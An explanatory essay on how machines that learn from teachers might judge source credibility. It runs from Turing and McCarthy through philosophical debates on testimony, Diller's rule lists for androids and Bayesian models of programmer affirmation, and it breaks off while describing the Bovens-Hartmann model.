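# Source credibility as a rule for machines that learn from what teachers tell them

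## What does it mean for a machine to learn by being told?

A machine can form a belief by observing something, as when it reads a thermometer, or by taking someone's word for it. Philosophers use the word testimony for any statement that a speaker offers as true and from which a hearer may form a belief. Remarks about the weather and encyclopedia entries are both testimony in this sense. As Nick Leonard (2021) notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, people learned much of what they know about history, science, politics and each other this way.

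The credibility heuristic is the rule that a hearer may treat as true whatever a credible speaker asserts. People follow it all day without much thought. Proposals for a machine that follows it date back to the first years of electronic computing. The rule matters more in practice now that there are language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text written by other people. Here, "teacher" means any speaker or text whose statements a machine should learn from. A machine's "belief" means a sentence that it stores and uses as a premise in reasoning and in choosing what to do. This use of the word does not imply that the machine has an inner life.

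### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a program that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that writing an adult mind by hand, at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, would take about sixty people fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. So he proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it.

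Turing taught a simple machine a few things with rewards and punishments, but he saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each one in effect answers a yes-or-no question, so a pupil needs ten to pick out one possibility from about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024), while a single sentence can be enough. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could address the machine in a language.

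Turing considered giving the machine a built-in system of logic and a store full of definitions and propositions. Each proposition would have a status, and his list of statuses includes well-established facts, conjectures, proved theorems and "statements given by an authority". In his example, the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine adds *Teacher says "Do your homework now"* to its well-established facts. Another of these facts is "Everything that teacher says is true". From the two together, the machine may derive "Do your homework now" and class that as well established too. The machine is built so that it then starts on the homework.

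That example is a command, which is awkward, because commands are neither true nor false. The pattern is easier to follow with an assertion. Suppose the teacher tells the machine that whales are mammals. Written out in full, the derivation has five lines:

1. Teacher says "Whales are mammals". (The machine records this from its input.)
2. Everything that teacher says is true. (This premise is already in the store.)
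3. If teacher says "Whales are mammals", then "Whales are mammals" is true. (This applies line 2 to the case.)
4. "Whales are mammals" is true. (This follows from lines 1 and 3.)
5. Whales are mammals. (The machine drops the quotation marks.)

The last step, though it looks trivial, takes the machine from a sentence about a sentence to a sentence about whales, without any observation of a whale. Line 5 rests only on the premises that the teacher said so and that the teacher is always right. Turing left these steps unstated and accepted inferences that would not satisfy "the most exacting logicians". They would be right to object, because a teacher who says "What I am now saying is false" produces a contradiction with line 2.

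Leaving out line 1 and storing "Whales are mammals" directly would save space but lose useful information, because a report and its content can be true or false independently. *Teacher says that whales are fish* is true if the teacher said so, even though whales are not fish. A machine that keeps the report can later drop the content and still have an accurate record of where the belief came from, which is called its provenance. It can also store both "Anna says the bridge is open" and "Ben says the bridge is closed" without contradiction. If it stored only "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed", it would hold a contradiction, which in classical logic entails every sentence.

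A report can be worth keeping even if the hearer rejects its content. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, points out that a statement the hearer disbelieves still gives him information about the speaker, such as what she thinks and what she meant to convey.

If line 2 is false, the conclusion still follows from the premises but is no longer guaranteed to be true. Suppose a teacher is right in 199 statements out of 200. The machine stores the one error as a well-established fact, like the true statements, and derives further errors from it. When it finds the mistake, that single counterexample refutes line 2, because "everything" allows no exceptions, and the machine loses its stated ground for the 199 true statements. A machine that could not give up line 2 would have to reject its own observation instead. Turing's passage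 does not deal with a mistaken or lying teacher, though he remarks a little later that learnt processes never give complete certainty, since "if they did they could not be unlearnt".

The natural repair is to weaken "everything" to "usually". Leonard gives an example: my friend said that he got a puppy; my friend usually speaks the truth, especially about this sort of thing; therefore he got a puppy. One false report no longer refutes the premise. But the conclusion is now only probable, and the doubt accumulates when a machine combines many such conclusions. If a teacher is right 95 times out of 100 and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty statements in an argument are true is only about 36 per cent.

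### Believing, obeying and acting

Turing's machine does the homework because it is built to carry out any imperative that counts as well established. One premise about the teacher therefore determines both what the machine believes and what it does. For human hearers, belief and compliance are separate matters. According to Sperber and colleagues, a speaker who asserts something typically claims epistemic authority, meaning enough standing as a source for the hearer to believe her, while a speaker who makes a request claims practical or moral authority, enough for the hearer to comply.

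Many people have credibility without authority, or the reverse. A traveller believes a stranger who says that the train leaves from platform 4, but has no duty to obey the stranger. A soldier may obey an officer while thinking the officer is wrong about the enemy's position. If a machine handled both assertions and orders by assuming that everything a certain speaker says is true, anyone who proved accurate about trains would gain command over it. The credibility heuristic covers only assertions, so a machine needs a separate rule for whom to obey.

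Acting on a statement is also different from believing it. When someone shouts that the building is on fire, a sensible person walks out first and decides later whether to believe it. If staying in a fire is ten thousand times as bad as the trouble of leaving, then leaving is worthwhile at any probability of fire above one in ten thousand, which is far too low for belief. Turing's list of statuses allows for this. A program could use a "statement given by an authority" in a plan that it can reverse, without adding the statement to the well-established facts from which it draws further conclusions.

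Understanding a statement also requires something like belief, though not belief itself. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy objects that champagne is too expensive for Joan to bring to dinner. Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because the reply would be irrelevant if it meant only that Joan has some money. To work this out, he has to interpret the remark as if he were going to accept it, but he may still decide that Barbara is wrong.

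### The advice taker

The American computer scientist John McCarthy made the next proposal for a machine that people could improve by telling it things. He presented it in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), a paper given at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. His advice taker, which he planned to design with Marvin Minsky, would store sentences in a formal language, draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any imperative it deduced. In a progress report at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. McCarthy hoped that an instructor who knew little or nothing about how the program worked inside could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it".

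McCarthy was reacting to programs that learned only in ways their programmers had foreseen. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, and it remembered lost games so that it could play differently next time. McCarthy thought no such scheme could discover an idea as abstract as the principle of the opposition in checkers. He believed a program can learn something only if it could also be told it, so the first job was to build a program that could be told things.

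Declarative sentences suited the purpose because the instructor can build on what the program already knows without needing to know its exact state. The instructor can also add an afterthought, since the order of the sentences matters little. McCarthy granted that a procedure written as imperatives runs faster and assumes no previous knowledge in the machine.

In McCarthy's design, the program adds whatever the instructor says as a premise, without Turing's intermediate line *Teacher says*. McCarthy took the instructor's credibility for granted. This matters because he defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. The more common sense such a program has, the further one false statement will spread through its beliefs.

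### Competence, honesty and reliability

A machine that cannot assume its instructors are right has to estimate how reliable they are. A source's reliability is how often its statements on a given subject are true, whether or not anyone has measured this. Its credibility is the hearer's estimate of that reliability. The estimate can be too low, as with a careful scientist who has a bad reputation, or too high, as with a successful fraud.

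The words "on a given subject" matter because a single figure for how truthful a person is would average over differences that the hearer needs to know about. Leonard observes that people's friends are probably very accurate about what music they like, but that at least some of them are much less accurate about politics.

For Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and honest, meaning she intends to share it. In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), Kourken Michaelian disputes much else in their account but calls this division standard. Both competence and honesty can vary with the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Her motive changes when she is selling, but her knowledge does not.

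Suppose an informant answers yes-or-no questions. She has the right answer in mind 90 per cent of the time and, independently of that, reports what she thinks 90 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Her answers are true in 82 per cent of cases. In 81 per cent she is both right and honest, and in 1 per cent she is mistaken but lies about what she thinks, so her answer happens to be true. Because an informant can be honest and wrong, or dishonest and right, a hearer who only counts true answers cannot tell whether a poor count is due to error or dishonesty.

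A machine can learn some of what a teacher says without estimating her credibility. The philosopher Paul Grice, whom Sperber and colleagues discuss, noted that a speaker who presents a logical argument expects the hearer to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because she said so. If a teacher gives a machine a proof and the machine checks every step, it has learned from her without trusting her about the proof. It relies on testimony for the claims it cannot or does not check.

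### Why the rule is a heuristic

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and is sometimes wrong. The credibility heuristic saves the effort of checking claims. A machine that reads in an encyclopedia that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain could in principle test this with an experiment. But it could not test every sentence in the encyclopedia, and it could not run any experiment to check what a king said in 1215.

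Hearers can also save effort in estimating credibility itself. Ideally, a hearer would judge each informant afresh for each topic, audience and situation. Sperber and colleagues note that such precise calibration takes a lot of effort, and that people commonly rely on general impressions, which take less. They cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov (2006), in which participants saw pictures of faces, either for a tenth of a second or with no time limit, and rated them on several traits. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73 for trustworthiness, higher than for attractiveness (0.69) or competence (0.52). People evidently form an impression of trustworthiness very quickly, and more time changes it only moderately. This agreement between quick and slow ratings is not evidence that either is accurate.

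The rule can therefore fail in two ways. A hearer may correctly estimate that a source is right, say, 95 per cent of the time, and still accept one of the 5 per cent of its statements that are false. Or the estimate may be wrong, in which case the hearer doesn't know how often the source is in error.

Much of the work on this problem uses degrees of belief between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. A statement's prior probability is the probability a hearer gives it before some piece of evidence arrives, and its posterior probability is the one the hearer gives it afterwards. In testimony the evidence is the report (line 1 of Turing's derivation), so the posterior is the probability of p given that the teacher said p. A machine might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30 per cent, hear a good forecaster announce rain, and raise it to 85. The same words from a poor forecaster might raise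 it only to 35. In these terms, the credibility heuristic is a shortcut in which the hearer simply believes the statement when the posterior would be high enough.

Sometimes a new belief contradicts the old ones. If a machine has stored "All swans are white" and a trusted teacher reports a black swan in Perth, the machine cannot just add the report to what it has stored. Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs to include new information while keeping the set consistent.

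## Should an agent believe what it is told unless it has a reason not to?

A driver asks a stranger the way to the nearest petrol station, and he tells her to turn right at the next corner. She turns right without asking how he knows. She has no record of his accuracy, and she could not check his answer without finding the petrol station some other way.

Philosophers disagree about what makes her belief reasonable. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker without evidence in his favour, as long as she has no reason to doubt him. Reductionists hold that she needs grounds for thinking him trustworthy, and that these must come from what she has perceived, remembered or inferred. The two positions are named for whether they reduce the justification for believing testimony to those other sources. Anyone who builds a machine that learns from teachers has to take a side, because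 the program must do something with a statement even when it has no other information about the speaker.

### The case for default trust

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought that God intended people to be social. According to the 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony, Reid held that God therefore gave people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching disposition "to confide in the veracity of others".

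Reid was describing human nature, whereas H. H. Price suggested a rule for hearers in *Belief* (1969): believe what others tell you "unless or until you have reasons for doubting it". Because this rule is an instruction, a single lie does not refute it. Antoni Diller, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, recounts in *Designing Androids* (2003) that Price's rule influenced him.

In 1993 the American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to show that a hearer is right to trust, which neither a disposition to trust nor a rule of trusting shows. His Acceptance Principle states that a person has a right to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless the person has stronger reasons not to. Roughly, he argued that an intelligible statement normally comes from a source that can reason, and that reason is a guide to truth. He concluded that an intelligible statement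 has, on the face of it, some connection with truth, and that a hearer can know this without having studied any speakers.

A competent liar can also reason, but she uses her reasoning to serve her own interests. Burge remarks that "lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness", which gives a hearer some reason to trust a speaker who has nothing to gain. But the hearer needs experience of people to tell who has something to gain, and to know which doubts to ignore. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a stranger gives directions in the same accent as another stranger who recently gave false ones. A hearer who did not know how little accents have to do with accuracy could take this as a reason for doubt, and she would then lose her right to believe him. Burge accepts that his principle needs this kind of support from experience.

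C. A. J. Coady (1992) argued from the nature of language that testimony must have some connection with truth, or there would be no testimony at all. He imagined Martians whose apparent reports always turn out to be false when a visitor checks them against the facts. The visitor would have no reason to think that the Martians were reporting anything, or that he had translated their words correctly.

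But this connection could be very loose. Elizabeth Fricker, an Oxford philosopher, replies that a language could survive a good deal of lying, and that the argument sets no limit on how often any one speaker lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the beliefs an interpreter must assume people get right are mostly dull ones, such as the belief that there is an earth. People seldom assert those, because they assert things they expect to be news to the hearer, and these are more likely to be wrong. Coady's argument may rule out a society of constant liars, but it gives the driver little help in deciding whether to believe one stranger.

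### Could anyone check enough?

David Hume is the usual representative of reductionism. In 1748 he wrote that people trust witnesses because they have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". Coady objected that nobody has compared nearly enough reports with the facts for this to be the reason. Few people have seen how blood circulates or walked the coastline on their maps. They usually confirm one report with another, so their evidence that testimony is reliable is largely more testimony.

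Checking every statement before believing it is also difficult in practice. Diller points out in *Everyday Belief-Acquisition* (2000) that investigating a statement properly takes a long time and requires taking many other statements for granted. He later estimated that a person hears and reads several hundred statements a day. Checking 300 statements at ten minutes each would take fifty hours.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, set out the anti-reductionist argument from these difficulties so that she could refute it. It has four steps:

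1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. In general, a hearer cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

Fricker accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. She agrees that nobody could show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on some testimony. Children learn their language and much of their picture of the world by trusting adults, and no one can later set aside everything they learned this way. But the driver needs only some reason to trust this man about this corner, not proof that testimony in general is reliable. To find that reason, she may use everything else she knows, including what other people have taught her.

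Fricker applies the division between honesty and competence to one statement at a time. To be trustworthy in making a statement, the speaker must be sincere and must also be competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it on this occasion, it would be true. Someone who is wrong about most things can still be trustworthy about what he had for breakfast. The hearer can reason that Anna said the shop is shut, that she was sincere, and that she is competent about whether it is shut, so it is shut. This argument needs premises about only one remark, whereas Turing's machine needed a premise about everything its teacher says.

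Fricker defines competence as a claim about what *would* be true because a plain conditional, such as "if Anna says the shop is shut, then it is shut", would be too easy to satisfy. Logicians count a conditional like this as true whenever its second half is true, so a hearer who had already seen the shut door would know that the conditional was true even if Anna had been guessing.

The hearer still needs evidence for both conditions. Fricker allows a hearer to assume by default that a speaker is sincere, provided she stays alert for signs of deceit in his tone and manner and finds none. Most people do this without noticing, and afterwards may be able to say only that he seemed normal. Fricker allows a default assumption of competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work, and familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, the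 hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. If a stranger at a bus stop says that house prices will fall next quarter, his evident sincerity is no reason to believe him.

How much this differs from default trust is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Goldberg and Henderson (2006), raises a dilemma for Fricker. If monitoring a speaker only means that the hearer would notice any signs of untrustworthiness, defenders of default trust can accept it. If it means that she must make a special effort, Fricker again faces the objection that nobody has time to check. Fricker replies that a true right to trust would excuse the hearer from monitoring altogether, and her version does not. The two views therefore differ only slightly when strangers talk about everyday matters, but they differ much more on difficult subjects, because there Fricker does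 not presume that the speaker is competent.

Monitoring speakers is useful only if hearers can tell who is untrustworthy. Fricker treats it as common sense that lies often show in a speaker's manner, because few people are expert deceivers, but Diller remarks that many people are quite bad at spotting a lie. If he is right, a hearer learns less from a speaker's manner than from knowing what the speaker stands to gain and which subjects people tend to get wrong.

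The two sides also differ about how common false statements are. Fricker calls them quite common, especially on some subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people overestimate the number because they remember the false statements they hear and barely notice the true ones. Neither gives a figure, and Fricker doubts that a single figure would be useful, since accuracy varies so much by subject. Her defaults depend on most people around her being sincere and right about everyday things. She says the defaults would no longer hold in a community where this was not so.

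Her reply to the argument from checking seems to me too strong to dismiss, but it assumes a hearer who already understands people.

Children acquire some of this understanding early. Harris and Corriveau's (2011) review of experiments, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that young children "keep track of the epistemic reliability of potential informants". A program lacks this understanding until someone builds it in or the program learns it. Until then, an instruction to believe people unless there is a reason for doubt gives the program almost no guidance, because it cannot recognize such a reason.

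### Diller's list of reasons for doubt

Diller tried to supply the missing reasons. He began working on the problem in 1999, when robot builders were focused on walking, grasping and vision. He thought they had overlooked how people get most of their knowledge. He found Price's rule too general because it treats a stranger's answer about the time the same as an article in an academic journal.

Diller (2002), in *A Model of Assertion Evaluation*, turned default trust into an ordered list of rules that a programmer could implement. An android checks an assertion against each rule in order, rejects the assertion if a rule applies, and believes it if none applies.

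| Rule | The android rejects an assertion if... | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an actor makes it during a stage play | Context |
| 2 | someone makes it in a role-play exercise for trainee counsellors | Context |
| 3 | the android knows the speaker to be unreliable | Speaker |
| 4 | the speaker does not know much about the topic | Speaker |
| 5 | the speaker's ideology is radically different from the android's | Speaker |
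| 6 | the speaker's main purpose is something other than telling the truth | Speaker |
| 7 | the speaker makes a lot of meaningless hand movements | Manner |
| 8 | it is obviously incoherent or inconsistent | Content |
| 9 | people often lie about the topic | Content |
| 10 | its content is out of the ordinary | Content |
| 11 | it plainly contradicts what the android already knows | Hearer |
| 12 | believing it would profoundly affect the android's plans, way of life or beliefs | Hearer |
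| Last | No condition: the android believes the assertion | |

Diller chose these rules to show the form, not to recommend them, because he thought that everyone has such a list and that the lists differ from person to person. A real list would be much longer. He sorted the possible entries into five groups.

Whether a hearer believes a sentence depends partly on context, meaning the social situation, and on what he knows about the speaker's character, expertise and motives. He is more likely to believe a lecturer in a lecture than a stranger in a pub who says the same thing. Even experts use what they know about the speaker. When James Watson was working on the structure of DNA, Jerry Donohue told him that his current model would not work. Watson took this seriously because Donohue knew more about hydrogen bonds than almost anyone and, in six months of sharing an office with him, had never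 held forth on subjects he knew nothing about.

Diller (2011), in *Testimony*, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peters and Ceci sent twelve published articles back to the journals that had printed them, with new names for the authors and their institutions. The journals recognised three, accepted one and rejected eight, most often for "serious methodological flaws". This fits the idea that reviewers rely on an author's reputation. But journals reject many papers, and reviewers often disagree, so the journals might have rejected some of the eight even under their original names.

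Manner covers hesitation, gestures and eye contact. Content covers contradictions and familiar lies such as "I'll call you". The last group concerns the hearer. Someone with no interest in rugby will accept a remark about last week's result without question, while a juror in a murder trial will hesitate over statements he would believe outside the courtroom.

Diller's list ends in Reid's and Price's default, but many of its exceptions come from Hume, the leading reductionist, who had already mentioned the speaker's character, his interest in the matter and his manner of delivery. An android that works through the list is also monitoring the speaker, much as Fricker requires. But when the stranger at the bus stop predicts house prices, Diller's android believes him unless it has information that makes one of the exceptions apply, while Fricker's hearer does not believe him, because she has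 no evidence that he is competent.

### The man from the water company

Diller imagines an android that looks after a housebound elderly person. A man comes to the door and says that he is from the local water company and that there will be no water between midnight and noon the next day. If he is right, the android needs to store water for drinking, washing and cooking. Diller does not apply his numbered rules to this caller, but it is easy to do so.

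The android has to assess both of the man's claims, starting with his claim to work for the water company. He is not performing in a play or training as a counsellor (rules 1 and 2). The android has never met him, so it has no information that he is unreliable, is ideologically hostile or has an ulterior motive (3, 5 and 6). He presumably knows who employs him (4). He keeps his hands still, and what he says is coherent, ordinary, consistent with what the android knows and not very important in itself (7, 8, 10, 11 and 12). That leaves rule 9, under which the android believes him if it has never heard of bogus callers, but rejects the claim if it has read that burglars in the area are posing as water-company staff. Diller notes that the android could know about the burglars only by having believed a newspaper or a broadcast.

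If the android believes that the man warning about the water works for the company, it has no reason to think him ignorant of the subject, so his warning reaches rule 12. Twelve hours without water would upset the household's plans. If the android counts this as a profound effect, it rejects the warning because of its importance.

Oddly, an android that has rejected the man's account of himself could still believe his warning. It does not believe that he works for the company, but it has not concluded that he is a burglar, and nothing on the list gives it a reason to distrust a speaker whose identity is in doubt.

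Diller suggests that the android might ask for identification, especially if the man also wants to come in and check the meter. The 2002 list does not allow for this, because its only outcomes are belief and rejection. In his 2011 notes, the android can also investigate at once or suspend judgement until it has time. Investigation still depends on testimony, since an identity card is a written statement and the water company's answer to a phone call is a spoken one. Meanwhile, the android can fill a few jugs with very little effort and without having to believe anyone.

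### Slower checking and better rules

The list has to be quick to apply, because someone listening to a friend's account of a holiday cannot stop to investigate each sentence. Quick judgements accept some falsehoods and reject some truths, so Diller added a second stage in which the hearer thoroughly checks a few important claims. These can be claims she already believes or ones she rejected earlier.

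There is no single method for this. A historian knows how to establish the date of the Battle of Hastings and a physicist knows how to measure the speed of light, but neither could probably do the other's work. Most people accept that a prion causes mad cow disease, but a scientist who studies the disease examines the evidence. Watson's reasons for listening to Donohue belonged to the quick stage, and Diller observes that the arguments in Watson and Crick's published DNA paper were completely different.

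The hearer can also improve the list of rules. According to Diller, she should aim to reject as few true assertions and as many false ones as possible, but these aims conflict. A hearer who keeps acquiring false beliefs should add a rule or widen an existing one. If she finds that several people who lied to her kept their hands still but stared her straight in the eye, she can add a rule to distrust unbroken eye contact. A hearer who keeps rejecting truths should narrow a rule or delete it. Rule 5, applied strictly, would stop an anti-communist from believing the Communist Party's website about the address of its own headquarters. Diller's revised version makes an exception for content that the ideology is unlikely to affect.

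An exception to one rule sometimes has to be added to others as well. In November 1987, some people died in a fire at King's Cross Underground station in London because they ignored warnings from staff and carried on with their journeys. Diller uses the case to amend rule 12, so that a hearer no longer rejects inconvenient information if there is a reasonable chance that doing so will kill him. Diller adds the same exception to rule 10, because the hearer would otherwise still reject the warning on the grounds that a fire in an Underground station is out of the ordinary. The exception protects the hearer's own life, but an android carer would need one that also protected the person in its care.

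Sometimes the list of rules can stay as it is, and only the beliefs that determine when a rule applies need to change. An android that considers Jones unreliable rejects his claim to have won £1,000 on a horse. If reliable people confirm the win, and other things Jones says also prove true, the android can change its opinion of Jones, and rule 3 will no longer apply to him.

The hearer can make any of these changes only if she notices her mistakes, and wrongly rejecting a statement is harder to notice than wrongly believing one. If she acts on a false statement, she may well find out that it was false, but if she rejects a true one, she usually does nothing, so nothing happens to correct her. A machine that learned only from the errors it happened to discover would therefore tend to become too suspicious. It could reduce this bias by occasionally checking a sample of the statements it had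 rejected.

### Lindsay's football rumours

Jonathan Lindsay, one of Diller's students, built a small system of this kind for his undergraduate dissertation in 2004. He named it "The Electric Monk", after a character in the work of the comic novelist Douglas Adams. As Diller explains in *Assessing Information Heard on the Radio*, the Monk believes things so that its owner doesn't have to. The following account comes from Diller's short summary of the project in *Automating Information Acquisition* (2014).

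The system read an internet message board about football transfers in England's top division. It dealt only with assertions that a particular player was about to join or leave a particular club, and it recorded who had posted each rumour and when. Lindsay picked out about ten factors that might matter, including the informant's credibility, how many false claims he had made before, how correct his punctuation was, and a measure of how many irrelevant statements he made. Unlike Diller's yes-or-no conditions, these factors had numerical values.

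Lindsay used evolutionary computation to produce the final rules. The program generated sets of rules at random, tested them and developed more successful sets over several generations. The final set performed "only slightly worse" than a human evaluator.

Transfer rumours suit this method because a player either moves or stays, and the program can then score its earlier judgements. Few everyday claims are settled so clearly. Diller's summary omits the number of rumours and both the program's and the human's scores, and a result close to a human's means little if the human was often wrong. Diller warns against basing too much on such a small project. The project does show that a program can find usable rules for rejecting testimony in one narrow field without a person choosing them.

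In 2014, before language models could search for documents and run calculations on request, Diller doubted that computers would ever manage the slower second stage. Search and calculation tools make checking faster, but a program that looks up a claim in another document still has to decide whether to believe that document.

### Where the list goes wrong

The order of the twelve conditional rules in the 2002 list does not affect which assertions an android believes. All twelve lead to rejection, so the android could apply them in any order as long as the instruction to believe came last. Order matters when the rules have different outcomes, as they do in the 2011 notes. For example, an android would investigate a claim that is both important and surprising if the rule about investigating important claims came first, but would reject it without investigation if the rule against surprising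 claims came first.

In both versions, what the android believes depends on the order in which it hears things. Diller describes an amateur Egyptologist who has read in all the major reference works that the pharaoh Akhenaten reigned from 1352 to 1336 BC. At a lecture he hears David Rohl argue for 1022 to 1006 BC, and under rule 11 he rejects the new dates. If he had heard Rohl first and believed him, the same rule would have led him to reject the reference works.

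Errors also accumulate as the list of rules grows. If each of the twelve rules wrongly applied to 5 per cent of true statements, independently of the others, the chance that a true statement would get past all twelve would be 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. The android would therefore reject nearly half the truths it heard. No amount of evidence in a speaker's favour could make up for this, because the conditional rules only provide reasons to reject a statement.

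In 1690 John Locke told a story about a Dutch diplomat who informed the King of Siam that lakes in the Netherlands sometimes froze so hard in winter that men could walk on them. The King replied that he had believed the diplomat's strange stories until then, because he took him for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie". The diplomat had seen the frozen lakes himself, but the King had spent his life in a hot country. Rule 10 would also have led the King to reject the report, however honest the diplomat was.

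Scientists made a similar mistake with the explorer William Beebe, who dived half a mile deep in 1934 and described the strange creatures he saw. They dismissed his reports, and his reputation recovered only when more people had seen the same animals. But deleting rule 10 would be a poor remedy because, as Diller says, a hearer without it would soon acquire some very strange beliefs, especially if she met someone who claimed that aliens had abducted him.

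Fricker argues that a hearer should first estimate how trustworthy the speaker is and then weigh that against the other evidence, without trusting the speaker less merely because the claim is hard to believe. On this view, the King should have judged how trustworthy the diplomat seemed before he mentioned the ice, and separately how likely the ice was apart from his word. The King did not keep the two judgments separate, and he wrongly concluded that the diplomat was lying.

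He also went further than rule 10 would have taken him. Rejecting an assertion, in Diller's sense, means leaving it out of one's beliefs, not believing the opposite. If an unreliable person tells an android that the Renaissance began in northern Italy, rule 3 leads the android to reject this true statement, but not to believe that the Renaissance began somewhere else. Programmers have to be careful here because some databases treat any statement they do not contain as false. A machine that worked this way would turn every wrongly rejected truth into a false belief, so a speaker who knew that it distrusted her could make it believe something false by telling it the truth.

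Diller admits that a choice between belief and rejection is a simplification, since people believe some things more firmly than others. In discussing default trust, the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions an advantage of plain beliefs, which is that qualified ones are harder to store, reason with and update. But the King had good evidence that the diplomat was honest and a lifetime's evidence that people can't walk on water. A rule that only accepts or rejects gave him no way to become slightly less sure that lakes stay liquid.

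## How much should one statement change a belief?

Suppose the King of Siam had at first given the diplomat's story about the ice one chance in 10,000 of being true, and had thought the diplomat a hundred times more likely to tell it if it was true than if it was false. After hearing the story, he should have been about 1 per cent sure of it. If a second traveller, equally trustworthy and unconnected with the diplomat, had told him the same story, he should have been about 50 per cent sure.

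### Bayes' rule for a report

The figure of a hundred is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if its content is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a change of belief. Call the statement p, and let R be the event that the teacher asserts it. To find the probability that p is true and the teacher asserts it, one can start from the probability of p or from the probability of R, and the results must be equal:

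P(p) × P(R given p) = P(R) × P(p given R)

The same reasoning applies if p is false:

P(not p) × P(R given not p) = P(R) × P(not p given R)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes P(R) and gives the odds form of the rule:

P(p given R) / P(not p given R) = [P(p) / P(not p)] × [P(R given p) / P(R given not p)]

The odds on p after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. (Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4.) A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The good forecaster's report, which raised the probability of rain from 30 to 85 per cent, has a ratio of about 13, and the poor forecaster's, which raised it only to 35 per cent, has a ratio of about 1.3.

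### A programmer's word

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, used the rule to describe how a machine could learn from its programmers. He used the term "programmer affirmation" for a statement that an AI believes on its programmers' word. His example was the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries, which a young AI might be unable to see for itself.

The AI starts out 10 per cent confident in the claim. It also has expectations about what the programmer will type. If the claim is true, it expects the programmer to say so 90 per cent of the time, to deny it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise to say nothing. If the claim is false, it expects a denial 80 per cent of the time and a mistaken affirmation only once in 10,000 cases. Yudkowsky counted the results in 100,000 imaginary worlds:

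| What the programmer types | Worlds where the claim is true | Worlds where it is false | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity leads to discoveries | 9,000 | 9 | 99.90% |
| Curiosity does not lead to discoveries | 100 | 72,000 | 0.14% |
| Nothing | 900 | 17,991 | 4.76% |

After a programmer affirms the claim, the AI could be in any of 9,009 worlds, and the claim is true in 9,000 of them. Prior odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9,000, give odds of 1,000 to 1 that the claim is true. Yudkowsky chose the proportions deliberately but admitted that he had made up the numbers, so they don't show how much an AI should believe real programmers.

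The AI's belief rises so high mainly because the programmer rarely affirms false claims. If the programmer were forgetful and affirmed true claims only 45 per cent of the time, the AI's belief would still reach 99.80 per cent. But if the programmer affirmed false claims 1 per cent of the time, it would reach only 91 per cent, and at 10 per cent it would reach only 50 per cent. Halving the numerator of the likelihood ratio has the same effect as doubling the denominator, but the numerator is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the ratio can reach the thousands only if the denominator is very small.

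Even rare typing errors can push the rate of false affirmations well above 1 in 10,000. Suppose the programmer leaves out the "not" once in a thousand times when typing "curiosity does not lead to discoveries". That adds 8 false affirmations per 10,000 cases to the original 1, so the AI's remaining doubt after an affirmation should be nine times as large. To confirm the original rate from the programmer's record, a machine would need to observe about 30,000 false claims without one mistaken affirmation.

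The AI also learns something when the programmer types nothing. Silence has a probability of 9 per cent if the claim is true and about 20 per cent if it is false, because this programmer is more likely to comment on a useful idea than on a useless one. The AI's belief therefore drops by about half. If the programmer were equally likely to keep quiet in both cases, the silence would not change the belief. The AI must also count the same silence only once. If it checked the keyboard every hour and treated each hour without a comment as equally strong new evidence, its belief would fall to 0.2 per cent in five hours.

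In Yudkowsky's scheme, the programmers also supply the AI's expectations about programmers, by affirming that what programmers say is closely tied to the facts. He denied that this was circular, because the AI can test how reliable the programmers are. But he granted that an AI that started out believing affirmations were worthless might not respond to any amount of reassurance. Such an AI would give every affirmation a likelihood ratio of 1, including the affirmation that the programmers are reliable.

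### When the hearer is unsure of the source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), proposed a model in which the hearer judges the statement and its source together. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn explain in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020) that the model allows only two kinds of source. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. The hearer does not know which kind she is dealing with.

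The model uses the prior probability h that the statement is true, the probability r that the source is reliable, and the probability a that an unreliable source would assert the statement anyway. It treats the statement's truth and the source's reliability as independent, since whether vaccines cause autism, for example, has no effect on the reliability of someone who says they do.

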